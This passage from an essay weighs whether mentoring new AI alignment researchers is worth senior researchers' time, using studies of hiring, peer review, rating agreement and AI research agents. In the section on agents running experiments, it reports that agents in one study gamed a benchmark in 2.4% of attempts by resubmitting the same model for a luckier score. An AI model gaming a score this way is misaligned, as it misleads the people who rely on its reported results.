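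If the organisation ignores the mentor's opinion, the value of the information is zero. It is also zero if the known candidate is worth only 80, because the organisation would then hire the newcomer whatever the mentor found. If a two-hour work test revealed just as much, the mentor would have wasted ten hours.

Suppose instead that the two-hour test is less accurate, and identifies only half of the excellent newcomers but never passes a bad one. The test is then worth 30 hours. Among the newcomers who fail it, 5.3% are still excellent, so mentoring one of them to find out is worth about 32 hours. Twelve hours of mentoring is still worthwhile, but 60 no longer is. A short test therefore doesn't have to be perfect to make long mentoring a poor way of finding talent, and programmes can measure how accurate the available tests are.

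Nanda already selects applicants in stages. They first spend about 12 hours on a research problem. The best 32 or so then do five weeks of online preparation, which end in a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight continue to the 12-week programme. Applicants therefore put in most of the time it takes to find out who is good. Nanda still calls his assessment of applications "super noisy".

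Some of the employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 found a three-month trial too short to tell people who can work independently from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which could screen four to five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Shorter trials make sense if the main benefit is finding talent, but they would give up much of the training, so anyone who thinks training is the larger benefit should oppose them. Employers also asked for standard written evaluations from mentors, because in ordinary academic references "every professor says their students are brilliant". Without something like this, what a mentor learns about a mentee may not change any employer's mind.

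Experimental evidence from a very different job suggests that finding talent can be worthwhile by itself. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) studied 3,767 people who had applied for data-entry work on the online marketplace oDesk at $3 an hour or less. She hired 952 of them at random for jobs of about ten hours and publicly rated each worker. Over the next two months, the job roughly tripled the earnings of previously inexperienced workers. Some workers who scored well also received a detailed public comment on their speed and accuracy. The added detail raised earnings further for those who had done well and lowered them for those who had done badly.

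Both groups had done the same work, so better skills can't explain the effect of the comments. Being hired didn't help workers while other employers could see only that they had a job, but their earnings improved once the ratings appeared. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of everyone's time, even though the jobs produced no usable output.

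That is about as weak as a project can get. But the time spent explaining a spreadsheet to a typist is much less valuable than a leading alignment researcher's, and ten hours of work probably reveal more about someone's ability in data entry than in research. The experiment makes the discovery argument credible, but it doesn't show that the argument holds when mentors' time is as valuable as it is in alignment.

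### Why employers may try too few newcomers

Without charitable programmes, employers might not try out newcomers even when the benefits exceed the costs. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, explains why. In his model, talent shows only on the job, and then everyone can see it. Newcomers can't afford to pay for their own trial, and they can't commit to staying at low pay if they turn out to be brilliant. An employer who discovers a star must therefore pay star wages or lose the person to a rival, so the employer bears the cost of the trial but gets little of the benefit.

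In a small version of the model with invented numbers, ability ranges evenly from 0 to 100, careers last ten years, the first year reveals each person's ability, and the number of jobs is fixed. An employer expects 50 from a newcomer, so it prefers any veteran above 50, and the workforce averages about 70. If employers instead dropped everyone who proved to be below 76, the average would rise to 76, and newcomers would hold nearly a third of the jobs instead of under a fifth. Veterans between 50 and 76 are Terviö's mediocrities. They are better than the average newcomer, but they hold jobs that the field could have used to find somebody excellent.

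*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (2022) uses four decades of performance data from one such market to identify these people. More than a fifth of the experienced people firms hired were worse than the average recent newcomer, and around 40% fell below the standard that would give the best workforce in the long run. But replacing the mediocre hires with newcomers would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

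Some of Terviö's assumptions fit alignment well. Employers told MATS that they learn much less about someone from interviews and publications than from having worked with them. They also prefer people who need little supervision, but any employer short of supervisors would, so this doesn't prove a market failure.

It is less widely known who is talented in alignment than on oDesk, because a mentor's opinion often reaches only the people who trust that mentor. An organisation that learns privately who is good can hire them before its rivals notice, so it has more reason to run its own trials. But a mentee whose mentor has few connections may stay unknown to everyone else.

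Terviö's assumption about money fits alignment worst. Charitable funders cover the newcomers' costs, and employers who care about the field should count a good hire elsewhere as a benefit. This would largely solve Terviö's problem if money were the only obstacle, but the field is short of mentors' time. In his model, trying a newcomer uses up a year in a job that a veteran could have filled. In alignment it also takes a senior researcher's attention, so the right number of trials is smaller than his argument alone would suggest.

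The model's result also depends heavily on long careers. If careers last two years instead of ten, the best cut-off falls from 76 to about 59, and using it raises average ability only from 58.3 to 58.6. Searching for talent is worthwhile because a good researcher, once found, remains useful for years. If AI systems will soon do the research, there is almost no reason to search widely.

### When agents can run the experiments

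AI agents now cheaply do some of the work mentees used to do for their mentors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten known problems in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

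For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They worked on seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

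The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But trying 150 variations is the sort of work a mentor might once have given a mentee. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a researcher. In an earlier experiment on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, including the cost of training models. A 12-week MATS stipend is about the same amount and pays for 480 hours of a person's time.

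Agents that can do a mentee's experiments reduce the project value in the formula, which makes the project a much smaller part of the reason to mentor. Suppose a mentee's experiments used to save the mentor 10 hours. Twelve hours of mentoring then broke even with a 0.2% chance of producing an extra strong researcher worth 1,000 hours. If agents can now do the same experiments with two hours of the mentor's attention, the mentee saves the mentor only those two hours, and the chance has to be 1%.

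It is less clear how agents change what a mentor gives up by mentoring. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their exciting research directions far outnumber the researchers available to pursue them. If agents let a mentor get three times as much done in an hour, each hour of mentoring displaces three times as much research. But a mentee who becomes a strong researcher will have agents too. If agents triple that person's output, the loss and the benefit rise together and the break-even chance stays the same. It rises only if agents help today's senior researchers more than they will help tomorrow's, or if agents eventually replace the researchers whom mentoring produces.

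Supervising agents may not be a good use of a mentor's hours either. Chen and colleagues ran agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and the human direction made no detectable difference. On problems with a reliable score, an experienced person seems to add little by choosing the approach. The agents' ideas also varied little. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic technique, which is similar to Wentworth's complaint about newcomers. When Chen and colleagues required more unusual methods, an AI judge rated the agents' winning methods as more novel than the humans' ideas. In a separate test, one of these winning methods did much better than the ordinary method and another did worse.

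The results come from problems that already have benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that they may not carry over to open-ended research, which has no score to optimise. Even with benchmarks, the agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Somebody still has to decide what to measure and notice when a good score is meaningless. A mentor who would have spent the week tuning a method against a benchmark now gives up very little by mentoring, but one who would have spent it working out what the benchmark misses gives up as much as before.

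Employers already expected this shift when MATS interviewed them. They thought that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors who mainly carry out technical work, and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. They also found that experienced engineers used agents far better, because juniors often accepted bad code without noticing. If a mentee can check agents' work, one hour of a mentor's advice leads to a week of supervised experiments, but otherwise the mentor has more to check.

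The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model the general problem in *Training in the Age of AI*. Juniors do routine work in exchange for training, and AI removes the need for that work while possibly making fully trained people more productive. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can make the career unviable. Rayo suggested to Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, that general principles are best to teach because they help people direct AI and judge its output.

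Alignment mentors are volunteers, so the threshold doesn't apply to them exactly, but the ratio still matters. On the problems Chen and colleagues studied, adding an experienced researcher's idea left the agents' results about the same, which suggests a ratio near 1. A mentor who trains somebody to do that work may be preparing them for a job that no longer exists. The ratio could be far higher for deciding which failures to look for, though nobody has measured it for that task.

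Chen did the study as an Anthropic fellow, and Wen and colleagues did part of theirs through the same programme. These mentees built the system in which agents ran experiments, rather than competing with the agents to run them. Agents have probably made that kind of project more valuable to a mentor.

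## Can anyone tell in advance which projects will matter?

If informed people could recognise a weak project before it started, mentors could turn it down and avoid most of the wasted time. Many defenders of mentoring say that nobody can do this reliably, while Wentworth thinks people already have plenty of evidence to go on. Some studies check whether researchers agree when they rate the same proposals, and a few also compare the ratings with what happened later.

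### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is the study closest to the decision a mentor faces. It asked 10 researchers to rate proposals for AI safety experiments. The study started from 93 pitches to Anthropic's fellows, each for a project that one or two people could finish in four months. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred questions that might have motivated the pitches and wrote new proposals for answering them. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each.

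Four of the 10 researchers rated each proposal from 1 (about what a typical language model would produce) to 5 (about what a full-time safety researcher would produce). They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, an average of six minutes per proposal. They then spent another hour discussing their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each group of three proposals, they also recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

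Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preference between two proposals with the preferences of two raters from another pair, since each pair held its own discussion. Coin flips would agree half the time. The raters agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, so talking did not bring the two pairs closer overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a rater felt strongly confident after discussion, when it reached 68%. At every other confidence level, before or after discussion, it was between 42% and 59%. Raters may have learned from discussion which of their opinions were solid. But they felt strongly confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion, so chance alone could easily move the 68% by 11 points in either direction.

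Raters also agreed more often when the difference between answers was large. When a strongly confident rater scored two answers to the same question at least two points apart, agreement rose to 83%, though on fewer than 20 comparisons. Baig and colleagues therefore required both strong confidence and a two-point gap for their benchmark, which contains 92 pairs of proposals with one preferred in each. They could check 85 of these pairs against other raters, who agreed with the preferred proposal 77% of the time.

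The 77% figure covers only pairs where somebody saw a large difference and felt sure about it. A mentor choosing between two reasonable proposals usually faces a harder choice, so the 53% figure is probably a better guide to how often a colleague would agree.

Language models did worse on the benchmark. Baig and colleagues tested 19, and the best, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so that result is only just distinguishable from luck. All the other models, including Claude Opus 5, scored within that range.

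Some of the models' errors have little to do with judging research. Their preferences shifted when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, although the instructions told them not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. The comparison also slightly favors people, because the preferred answers came from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone.

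### Agreement and accuracy

Nobody carried out any of the 135 proposals, so nobody knows which ones the raters should have preferred. The level of agreement between raters can understate or overstate how good their judgment is.

Suppose one proposal in every pair is better, and each rater identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Raters who are right 62% of the time would then agree only 53% of the time. So raters can have some skill even if they agree barely more often than chance. On the same assumptions, 77% agreement would mean that each rater is right about 87% of the time.

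But the raters' errors may not be independent. All 10 came from MATS or from Constellation, a research centre for AI safety, and they may have picked up the same fashionable beliefs about what matters. If those beliefs are mistaken, the raters will often agree and be wrong. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the extreme example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. Their decisions would be perfectly consistent, but they would choose badly. The paper adds that if reviewers must make errors, it may be better for them to make different ones, because one committee can then accept a kind of paper that another wrongly dislikes. Similarly, if all mentors share a prejudice against some line of research, no newcomer will get to try it.

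The raters also had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, and sometimes judged work outside their own area. More senior mentors might do better. They would probably also take longer than six minutes, which should prevent some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 6% to text that confused both people, and 9% to one rater not knowing about relevant earlier work.

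Careful reading would help less with the two largest categories of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the raters disagreed about predictions, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. An experiment could settle some of these disagreements. In another 21%, the raters weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which no experiment on the proposal itself would resolve.

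This is a problem for critics who want mentors to refuse weak projects. One informed person's low opinion of a plausible proposal is poor evidence that another will agree. A critic who skims a list of projects and finds most of them weak may be right, but an equally qualified reader might object to different ones.

### Ratings compared with later results

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out research ideas, which Baig and colleagues could not do. They recruited 43 researchers to work on ideas that reviewers had already scored. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24, and all were new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher chose some topics, received a random idea on one of them, and worked on it for about 100 hours without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They could change details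 such as the dataset, but not the central method. New reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the resulting short papers.

Before the work began, reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 and the experts' ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the averages were 3.4 and 4.0. That final difference could be due to chance, but the scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more. Reviewers had initially preferred a group of ideas that turned out no better than the other group, and possibly worse.

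Early ratings also did little to pick out the better ideas within each group. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for the experts' ideas and −0.09 for the model's. The more exciting reviewers found the model's ideas beforehand, the less exciting they tended to find the results (a correlation of −0.32).

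These correlations are very imprecise. With only 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. Each score also averages only a few reviewers' opinions, and the resulting noise would hide part of any real relationship. The study gives some reason to distrust early ratings, but it can't show that they are useless.

The reviewers' comments help explain why the scores moved. In the first round, many reviewers assumed an idea would work when they scored it, and one admitted that this was "pretty hard to predict". In the second round they could see the results. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs, which almost nobody had raised earlier. A good mentor could have asked about comparisons and costs on the first day, but only running the experiment could show whether the method worked.

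On the review form used for the final scores, a 4 meant that a paper was acceptable work but not good enough for a major AI conference. The researchers who did this work had written an average of about 15 papers each. If experienced researchers usually produce unremarkable papers after spending 100 hours on plausible ideas, a newcomer's unremarkable poster isn't strong evidence that the mentor chose badly or that the newcomer lacks ability. Mentees do have one advantage over these researchers, because they can change the method or drop the idea when it starts to fail.

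MATS has comparable data on alignment research itself. Its reviewers grade each mentee's research plan. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are two versions of the plan) compares those grades with later publications in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. The correlations with publishing anything were +0.08, −0.03 and +0.04. For the number of publications, they ranged from −0.04 to +0.04. MATS describes the relationship as modest but generally positive, which seems generous. Across all three cohorts, the correlation with publishing is about 0.02, give or take 0.12, so a strong relationship is very unlikely but a weak one is possible.

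These figures are better evidence of whether grades predict papers than of whether they predict importance. A plan can earn a high grade because the work might reduce risk, and then lead to no paper. Mentees may also have published something other than the project they planned, and the ninth cohort had little time to publish anything. MATS also compared the grades with mentor evaluations and found correlations of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 in successive cohorts. The newest grading scheme may measure something different from what mentors value, or the correlations may be mostly noise.

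### Poor papers are easier to spot than great ones

Machine-learning conferences offer much larger samples, although reviewers have an easier task than mentors because they read the finished paper. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, and sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Committees deciding at random would have disagreed on 37.5%, according to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021).

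The committees agreed least about which papers to accept. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. Of the 123 papers that the first committee rejected, the second also rejected 101, or 82%, compared with the 73% expected by chance. For later conferences, *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* cites an analysis that put 45% of submissions in 2015, and 30% in 2016, in a "messy middle" where reviewers agreed little more than at random.

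Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited each submission. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the rejected papers, many of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

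Part of this difference may be a statistical effect. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and scores can't predict much among papers that scored nearly the same. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* suggests this as the likely reason for the correlation near zero. A rough calculation partly supports this. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, the conference accepted the top quarter strictly by score, and scores predict citations equally well throughout the range. A correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would then imply about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The measured 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05, so reviewers seem to have been somewhat worse at ranking the accepted papers, though the evidence is not overwhelming.

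Reviewers also judged whether a paper might have a major impact, and those judgements predicted citations among accepted papers a little better (0.16). Their confidence in their reviews was a stronger predictor still (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers found easier to use. In both TASTE and the NeurIPS data, raters' confidence added information to their scores, so programmes that ask reviewers for scores should probably also ask how confident they are.

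Citations are a doubtful measure of whether a project mattered, especially in alignment, where a popular result may do little to reduce risk. *TastyBench* (2025) found that language models were bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, but it also suggested that citations may be a flawed measure.

The correlations are easier to compare when converted into the chance that the higher-rated of two projects turns out better. If both the ratings and the results follow a bell curve, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. These data fit a bell curve only approximately, particularly the publication counts.

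| Source | What people rated | Later result | Correlation | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Experts' ideas | Review after about 100 hours of work | 0.16 | 55% |
| Si and colleagues | A language model's ideas | Review after about 100 hours of work | −0.09 | 47% |
| MATS | Mentees' research plans | Number of publications | −0.04 to +0.04 | 49–51% |
| Cortes and Lawrence | Rejected papers | Citations after seven years | 0.22 | 57% |
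| Cortes and Lawrence | Accepted papers | Citations after seven years | 0.05 | 52% |

On these measures, experienced people choosing between two plausible pieces of research do at best slightly better than chance. This favours the defenders' view of projects, but it doesn't show that the same people are equally bad at judging applicants.

### Judgment with feedback from experiments

Researchers make many of their decisions after a project has started, when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) separates this skill from the choice of a question. It gives a model eight open-ended problems from AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the outcome, and the model decides what to try next until its budget runs out. The standard for each problem was the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts.

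The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Yet models have struggled to beat chance on TASTE, where they choose between proposals without seeing any results.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split when it compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

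Choosing questions may be harder, or it may only be harder to grade. TasteVal can score a model against an experimental result, while TASTE has to rely on researchers' opinions, which vary a lot. In either case, a mentor who is unsure whether a technique will work may learn more from a first experiment than from another hour of argument. AI agents reduce the work that experiment takes, so there is less reason to commit to a whole project based only on a proposal.

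### Reasons to filter and to stop early

The ratings evidence gives some support to the argument that mentors should back many projects because nobody knows which will matter, but almost all of it comes from projects that had already passed a filter. Baig and colleagues generated many drafts and kept the best through several rounds of selection. Si and colleagues used ideas designed to be feasible within three months. The MATS plans came from people who had passed a demanding selection process and were working with a mentor. Even a skilled judge will struggle to rank projects that are all fairly good.

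Clearly poor projects are easier to identify. A mentor doesn't need to forecast the future of alignment to reject a proposal that repeats a published experiment, costs ten times the available budget or could not change anyone's mind whatever the result. Agreement in TASTE was higher on large score gaps, and NeurIPS reviewers had more success with low-scoring papers. Both findings suggest that people can recognise some bad work.

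Filtering plausible projects harshly is riskier. Suppose ratings correlate at 0.16 with eventual value, as they did for the experts' ideas in Si and colleagues' study, and a programme mainly cares about the best tenth of projects. Dropping the lowest-rated tenth would save 10% of the mentoring and lose about 6% of those best projects. Dropping the lower-rated half would save half the mentoring but lose nearly 40% of them. The second policy still produces more of the best projects per hour of mentoring, so it makes sense when mentors are very scarce, but a programme with mentors to spare would needlessly lose many of the projects it hoped to find.

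Using more raters could improve these odds and would take little time. If the 53% agreement in TASTE reflects a small amount of real skill and the raters' errors are independent, the average score from about a dozen raters would be roughly as repeatable as the average from a NeurIPS committee, where the two committees' scores had a correlation of 0.55. At six minutes each, a dozen raters would spend a little over an hour on a proposal, about a tenth of the 12 hours in a light mentoring arrangement. Averaging can't remove a prejudice that all the raters share, so a programme would want raters with different views of the field.

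Uncertainty about projects is also a reason to try them briefly and stop the ones that go badly. Suppose a mentor has 10 plausible projects, one of which will matter, and nobody can tell which in advance. Supervising all 10 for 12 hours each takes 120 hours and finds the important one. Working on each for two hours, then continuing with the four that look best for another 10 hours each, takes 60 hours. If the important project has an 80% chance of being among those four, the mentor needs an average of 75 hours per important project found, instead of 120.

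The early signal doesn't need to be very good for a short trial to be worthwhile. Choosing four projects at random would keep the important one 40% of the time, and the mentor would then need 150 hours per important project, which is worse than supervising them all. The trial is the better policy if the early signal raises the important project's chance of being kept above 50%, where the two policies break even. All these figures are illustrative.

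Some people already work this way. Perez tries to get a first result within a day, and Garrett, Chu and Johannes abandoned their first project within three weeks. The main danger is that early stopping favours work that shows results quickly. After two weeks, a theoretical project that will succeed may look just as confused as one that will fail, and a mentor who stops every project without a promising graph will end up supervising only projects that produce graphs. For slow work, it would be fairer to agree beforehand on what the mentee should understand by a certain date, and to judge the project by that.

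Stopping a project also doesn't have to mean dropping the mentee. If the point of mentoring is to train or find researchers, the mentee can move to a better project and use what they learned from the weak one. A programme that keeps a weak project going to the end because the mentee is promising has confused the decision to keep the mentee with the decision to continue the project, and it may be wasting the mentee's time as well as the mentor's.

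Mentors have good reason to be modest when a mentee prefers a different project, because it is hard to predict which projects will matter. If a mentor's ratings are about as accurate as the ratings of experts' ideas in Si and colleagues' study, the mentor would pick the better of two plausible projects about 55 times in 100. A mentee who cares much more about the other project, or already has the skills for it, could easily make up that difference. The mentor's judgment deserves more weight when the gap between the projects is large, or when the mentor can point to a specific flaw the mentee has missed.

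## Can strong researchers be spotted without mentoring them?

Kidd's case for careful selection depends on people being easier to judge than projects. But if people are very easy to judge, the discovery effect stops being a reason to mentor, because a programme could find strong researchers with a test or an interview. The case for mentoring would then have to rest on training or on what the mentor gains.

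### Sixty first impressions

An anonymous senior researcher once checked how well they had judged newcomers. They listed people they had met before 2021, 60 of whom were junior and already motivated by AI safety. They guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising the person seemed now, often after looking up what that person had done since. The results are in an appendix to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, an essay from early 2023.

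The average rating rose by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so first impressions were neither too harsh nor too generous overall. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so roughly a third of the newcomers' ratings moved by more than 1.37 points, which is a lot when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who eventually looked most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

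How well these first impressions predicted later ratings depends on how widely the ratings varied, which the researcher didn't report. If the ratings were spread evenly across 5, 6, 7 and 8 both times, the correlation between first and later ratings would be about 0.25. If they had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would be nearly 0.6. The eventual best two are weak evidence for the lower correlation, since the chance that at least one of them would start out below average is about even at 0.25 but only about one in nine at 0.6.

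Even this may overstate how accurate the first impressions were. The researcher made both ratings in hindsight, and it is easy to remember having been impressed by somebody who has since done well. But the first rating was based on a single meeting, so the exercise shows little about what a structured interview or a research task could reveal.

People with the highest first ratings usually stayed about as promising or slipped a little. The researcher thought most of them would find a job in AI safety or do something similarly good, but didn't expect them to become top researchers. Low first ratings changed much more and tended to rise. Chance alone would produce some of this, because an extreme rating is partly luck. But a programme that mainly wants a few exceptional people still has a problem, since some of them will be among those it first found unimpressive.

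### What an application can tell a programme

Selectors who read an application can also use past work, references and test scores. An analysis of MATS applicants, dated 10 May 2026, compares this material with mentors' evaluations of the applicants who got in. The analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website, though it uses records that presumably came from MATS. The samples are small, with 55 to 71 mentees per cohort in the main comparisons.

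MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measures how much of the variation in mentor evaluations is explained by mentees' coding scores, education, experience and reviewer scores together. Reviewer scores existed only for the two later cohorts. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers only the coding test.

| MATS cohort | Variation in mentor evaluations explained by applications | The same, corrected for chance | Chance that an admitted applicant had a higher coding score than one not admitted | Correlation of coding score with mentor evaluation |
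|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 8% | 0% | 71% | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 34% | 23% | 70% | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 26% | 12% | 78% | +0.02 |

The analysts say the explained share was under 25% in every cohort, which doesn't match their own figures for the last two. Those figures are probably too high, because a formula with several inputs always fits some of the noise in a small group. If the formula had five inputs in the seventh cohort and nine in the others, as the description suggests, random inputs would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17%. The standard correction for this gives the lower figures in the table.

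The data also make applications look less useful than they are, because they cover only people who were admitted. The weakest applicants, whom an application might identify most easily, are missing. Suppose an application score correlates at 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top tenth by score. Among those admitted, the correlation would be only about 0.23, and the score would explain 5% of the variation in performance instead of 25%. MATS doesn't select on one score, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

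Mentor evaluations are also an imperfect measure. If two mentors scored the same mentees and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, even an application that measured ability perfectly could explain only half the variation in one mentor's scores. Grades for mentees' research plans barely correlate with the evaluations either, so it isn't obvious that the evaluations are more accurate than the applications.

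### Why a useful test can look useless

The coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them. With the three cohorts pooled, the correlation between test scores and mentor evaluations was about −0.09, give or take 0.14, so a strong positive relationship among mentees is very unlikely. The analysts recommend that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

They may be right, but a sensible admissions process could produce the same pattern. Suppose a programme admits everyone whose coding and research scores, each out of 10, add up to at least 14. An applicant with 4 for coding needs 10 for research, while one with 9 for coding can get in with 5. Both might impress a mentor equally. Coding scores would then not predict which mentees impress their mentors, even though both skills matter and the programme was right to test them.

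Better coders also tended to get lower marks for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. This fits Habryka's worry about recruiting people for their technical skill, but again selection may explain it. An applicant who codes badly needs some other strength to be accepted, such as a strong commitment to AI safety.

Kidd had cited rising coding scores and mentor evaluations as signs that mentees were improving. The coding scores now look like poor evidence of that. The average mentor evaluation stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, which supports neither the steady rise Kidd described nor the decline Habryka described. Because the mentors changed between cohorts, the quality of mentees might still have changed even though the average didn't.

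For the summer 2026 cohort, language models graded the applications, and 393 applicants in the last stage also took a test of research taste, in which they assessed an invented research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade on the test and 12% of those with the bottom grade. Test scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with application grades, so the test may measure something the application grades don't. But in MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, no extra test clearly improved on the application grade in predicting whom mentors ranked.

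A mentor's ranking is another guess about how the applicant will do, and that cohort had no evaluations yet. Tests of research taste are also hard to grade without agreed answers, and researchers in the TASTE study agreed only slightly more often than chance about which of two proposals was better. MATS still kept standard tests of research taste and technical skill for its September 2026 applicants to empirical research, which should eventually show whether the scores predict performance.

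The application grade seems most useful for ruling people out. Mentors almost never ranked the applicants with the lowest grades, even among those who reached the last stage. Screening by grade takes mentors very little time, but this result would be weaker evidence if they had seen the grades before deciding. The analysts consider fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork".

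Applications did somewhat better at predicting publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tested a formula based on application data. Given one mentee who went on to publish and one who didn't, the formula identified the right one 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. The analysts fitted and tested the formula on the same groups of 21 to 87 people, so it would do worse with new applicants. An applicant's existing publication record was the strongest predictor in the two latest cohorts. That helps a programme find people who will keep publishing, but not promising newcomers who haven't yet had the chance to publish.

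### An exam that does predict research

In mathematics, tests can help identify future researchers. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants, all under 20, solve six problems for up to 42 points. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations later in life. An 11-point difference, about one standard deviation, was associated with roughly 30% more publications.

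The test predicted later achievement even though every contestant had already passed a national selection. Gold medallists who went on to a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes. Scores on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than scores on the easier ones, so a test may need very hard questions to distinguish excellent people from good ones.

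The alignment field may not be able to copy this. An Olympiad problem has a known solution and resembles part of a mathematician's work, but much of the difficulty in alignment research is choosing the problem. The sample was also about 70 times the size of a MATS cohort in the table. Modest relationships are much easier to detect in a sample that large, so a programme with 60 mentees could have an equally good test without its staff being able to tell.

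Finding talented people also isn't enough to make them researchers. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% less and had 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't establish why, though weaker universities and better pay outside mathematics are plausible reasons. If something similar happens in alignment, a test would identify people who still need money, contacts or supervision before they can contribute to the field.

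General academic tests have a worse record. Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) found in *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* that scores on the GRE, the standard American entrance exam for graduate study, didn't help predict which students at Vanderbilt University would finish a doctorate or publish more first-author papers.

### What a former supervisor knows

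A study at the University of North Carolina offers some evidence that supervision reveals more than tests. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) examined 280 doctoral students who started between 2008 and 2010. Exam scores, grades and months of research experience didn't distinguish students who later published several first-author papers from those who published none. Interview ratings didn't either, although applicants usually had five half-hour interviews, each with a different professor. With about 300 applicants a year, those interviews took about 750 hours of professors' time annually.

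Ratings from the people who wrote recommendation letters, usually former research supervisors, did predict publications. Students with the best ratings published an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with about 1.14 for the two lowest-rated groups. The letter writers had watched applicants do research, while the interviewers had talked to them for half an hour.

The advantage was still modest. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a correlation of about 0.23, enough to pick the more productive of two students 57% of the time. The study has the same limitation as the MATS data, because it includes only students who got in and chose to attend. The interviews may have helped by screening out unsuitable applicants, whom Hall and colleagues couldn't follow.

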